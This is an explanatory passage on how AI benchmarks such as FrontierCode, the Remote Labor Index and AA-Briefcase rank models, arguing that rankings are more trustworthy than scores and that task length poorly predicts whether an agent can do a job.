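FrontierCode and the Remote Labor Index rank the four models they share in the same order, but the gaps between the models are very different. Fable 5.2 is only slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 at writing code that a maintainer would accept, yet it completes almost twice as many freelance projects.

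On AA-Briefcase, the gap between two models can depend on how the same work is judged. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon have almost equal rubric scores, but Opus 5.5 leads by 189 Elo points, which means winning about three comparisons in four. Presumably the comparisons reflect qualities that the rubric leaves out, though they could also reflect a preference for a particular style.

A benchmark's ranking of models seems more reliable than its scores. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index more than doubled the newest models' scores but still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A clear lead can therefore help a company choose between two models for work like the benchmark's, but the scores are much less useful for deciding how much of its own work to hand over.

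Even the length of a job is a poor guide to whether an AI agent can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that jobs on the Remote Labor Index that take people longer were not generally harder for agents, although longer tasks do tend to be harder for AI systems in coding. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. To find out whether an agent can do a particular job, a company may still have to give it a few real examples and ask the people who need the work to judge the results.
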